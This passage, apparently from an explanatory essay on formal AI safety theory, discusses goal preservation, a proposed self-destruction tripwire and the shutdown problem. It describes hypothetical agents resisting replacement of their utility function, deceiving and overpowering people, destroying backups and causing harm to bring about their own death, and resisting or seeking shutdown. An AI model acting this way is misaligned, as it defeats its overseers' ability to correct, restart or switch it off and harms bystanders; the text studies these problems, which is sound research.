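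The guarantee covers only situations that the agent's own actions can lead to. It also assumes that the agent knows when and how it would modify itself by acting, which a real system would have to learn. So Omohundro's drive to keep one's goal exists only if the agent can foresee the effects of a change and judges them by its present goal.

Under those conditions, the drive will lead a realistic agent to resist if its designers notice that they wrote the wrong utility function and want to replace it. If the replacement is as bad for the old goal as in the chess example, the agent would give up as much as 4.5 units of utility to prevent it. Everitt and his co-authors add that such an agent might also remove any exploration its designers had built in, because exploring usually lowers expected utility.

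The threat of termination can weaken an agent's drive to preserve its utility function. Omohundro gives the example of defeated military systems, which would rather accept a change that preserves some of their goals than be completely destroyed. In the chess example, the realistic agent would reject the new utility function, worth 1.5, if it could keep the old one, but would accept it if the only alternative were deletion, worth 0.

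*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025), by Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler, denies that rationality requires an agent to keep its goal. It argues that an agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, so it isn't failing to pursue a goal that it has. This doesn't affect Theorem 16, which assumes that the agent chooses by its current utility function, while the paper disputes the philosophical claim that choosing otherwise would be irrational. The realistic agent decides whether to modify itself while it still has its old utility function, and by that function the modification is worth 1.5 and the alternative 6.

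Gallow finds that keeping one's desires is the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. In his example, Sia can keep her desires and then choose between a and b, or change them in a way that guarantees she will choose a. Keeping them lets her pick the better of two outcomes, while changing them leaves her with only one. If all three outcomes are equally likely to be the best, she keeps her desires two thirds of the time.

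### An agent built to destroy itself

Because the reward range affects whether an agent seeks death, Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using it as a tripwire, a mechanism that stops an AI before it becomes dangerous. Existing proposals need a precise condition that the agent must not violate, and a clever enough agent might find a way round it. An agent with only negative rewards would need no such condition, because it would already seek death and would destroy itself once it was capable enough, instead of improving itself further. Martin and colleagues admit that a death-seeking agent is itself a safety risk, and they regard giving it a fairly safe way to destroy itself as a significant design challenge.

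The first difficulty is that the tripwire may trigger too late. Under Theorem 8, the agent takes a fatal action as soon as one is available, however modest its abilities, so the designers have to put death out of its reach to get any work out of it. The tripwire then triggers when the agent learns to get past that barrier, and it may learn to harm people long before that.

The agent may also do a great deal of damage to bring about its own death. Suppose that working brings a reward of −0.4 at every step, and that its operators will switch it off only if it becomes dangerous, which brings −1 per step. Harm to other people doesn't otherwise affect its rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9, working forever is worth −0.4, while one dangerous step followed by death is worth −0.1. The agent would accept up to 4 such steps to escape its work, and up to 50 with a discount factor of 0.99.

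An agent that wanted to stay dead would also not rely on being switched off, because people who want its work done would probably restart it. In the formal model, a restart with the memory intact supplies the next percept. If the chance of a restart is 50%, being switched off now has a value of half of −0.4, or −0.2. Spending one more step destroying the backups and then dying for certain has a value of −0.04. A death-seeking agent can therefore have the same reasons as Omohundro's chess robot to deceive and overpower the people around it.

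False beliefs about risk can also disable the tripwire, which relies on the agent seeking its own death. By Theorem 11, an agent that keeps surviving stops believing that it is in danger. If it repeatedly fails with a method of self-destruction that works only occasionally, it may therefore conclude that the method never works and give up.

Other agents could achieve their goals without becoming harmless. AIμ counts as dead once its percepts stop, so its easiest way to die might be to cut its own sensor cable, but a real machine's motors might keep running. An agent with a delusion box could set its reward to 0 at every step. If 0 is the highest possible reward, this is as good for the agent as death, and any penalty for dying would make it prefer to live.

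The proposal depends on interpreting the missing probability as death. If it is interpreted as ignorance instead, an agent with only negative rewards has no reason to seek silence.

### Letting an agent be switched off

Martin and colleagues offer their proposal as a contribution to solving the shutdown problem, which Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong discussed in a 2015 paper, *Corrigibility*. The problem is to design an agent that does useful work but doesn't resist when its operators try to switch it off. Ideally, it wouldn't try to cause its own shutdown either.

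Neither choosing a reward range nor setting a fixed death-reward keeps the agent neutral about being switched off. With a death-reward of 0.6, the agent has a reason to resist being switched off while its work is going well and its future is worth 0.8. After a setback lowers that value to 0.3, it has a reason to get itself switched off. It is neutral only when its future is worth exactly 0.6.

One could instead compensate the agent, so that termination is always worth as much as carrying on. Let W again be the value an action would have if the next percept were certain to arrive. With a loss of L and a compensation of W, the action is worth

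(1 − L) · W + L · W = W.

Normalisation removes the loss from the formula, so the agent acts as if it could not die. In the perilous environment, this would lead it to take the deadly action every time.

To avoid this, the designers would have to compensate the agent for an operator's shutdown but not for a fire. They can't do this with semimeasure loss, because the percepts stop in both cases. Shutdown would need its own percept, with a reward that depends on the history before it. Even then, the agent would only be indifferent to the shutdown button. If the button broke, the agent would have no reason to use any resources to repair it.

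The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed an agent that has preferences between lives of the same length but none between lives of different lengths. No choice of rewards can produce these preferences in a value maximiser. If a short life and a long one are both worth 0.8, a value maximiser is indifferent between them, and raising the long life to 0.81 makes it prefer the long one. Thornley's agent would still have no preference, so the improvement wouldn't give it a reason to resist shutdown.

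These theorems don't apply directly to current language models. They concern policies that maximise an exactly defined value using explicit probabilities, and training doesn't guarantee that a model contains either. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats it as an open empirical question whether trained frontier systems represent shutdown as undesirable. It cites Turner's own warning that trained policies don't optimise reward, as well as a 2023 argument by Krakovna and Kramar that comes closer to trained systems. They argue that an agent which has learned a goal compatible with its training is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation, but they too assume that training has produced an agent with a goal.
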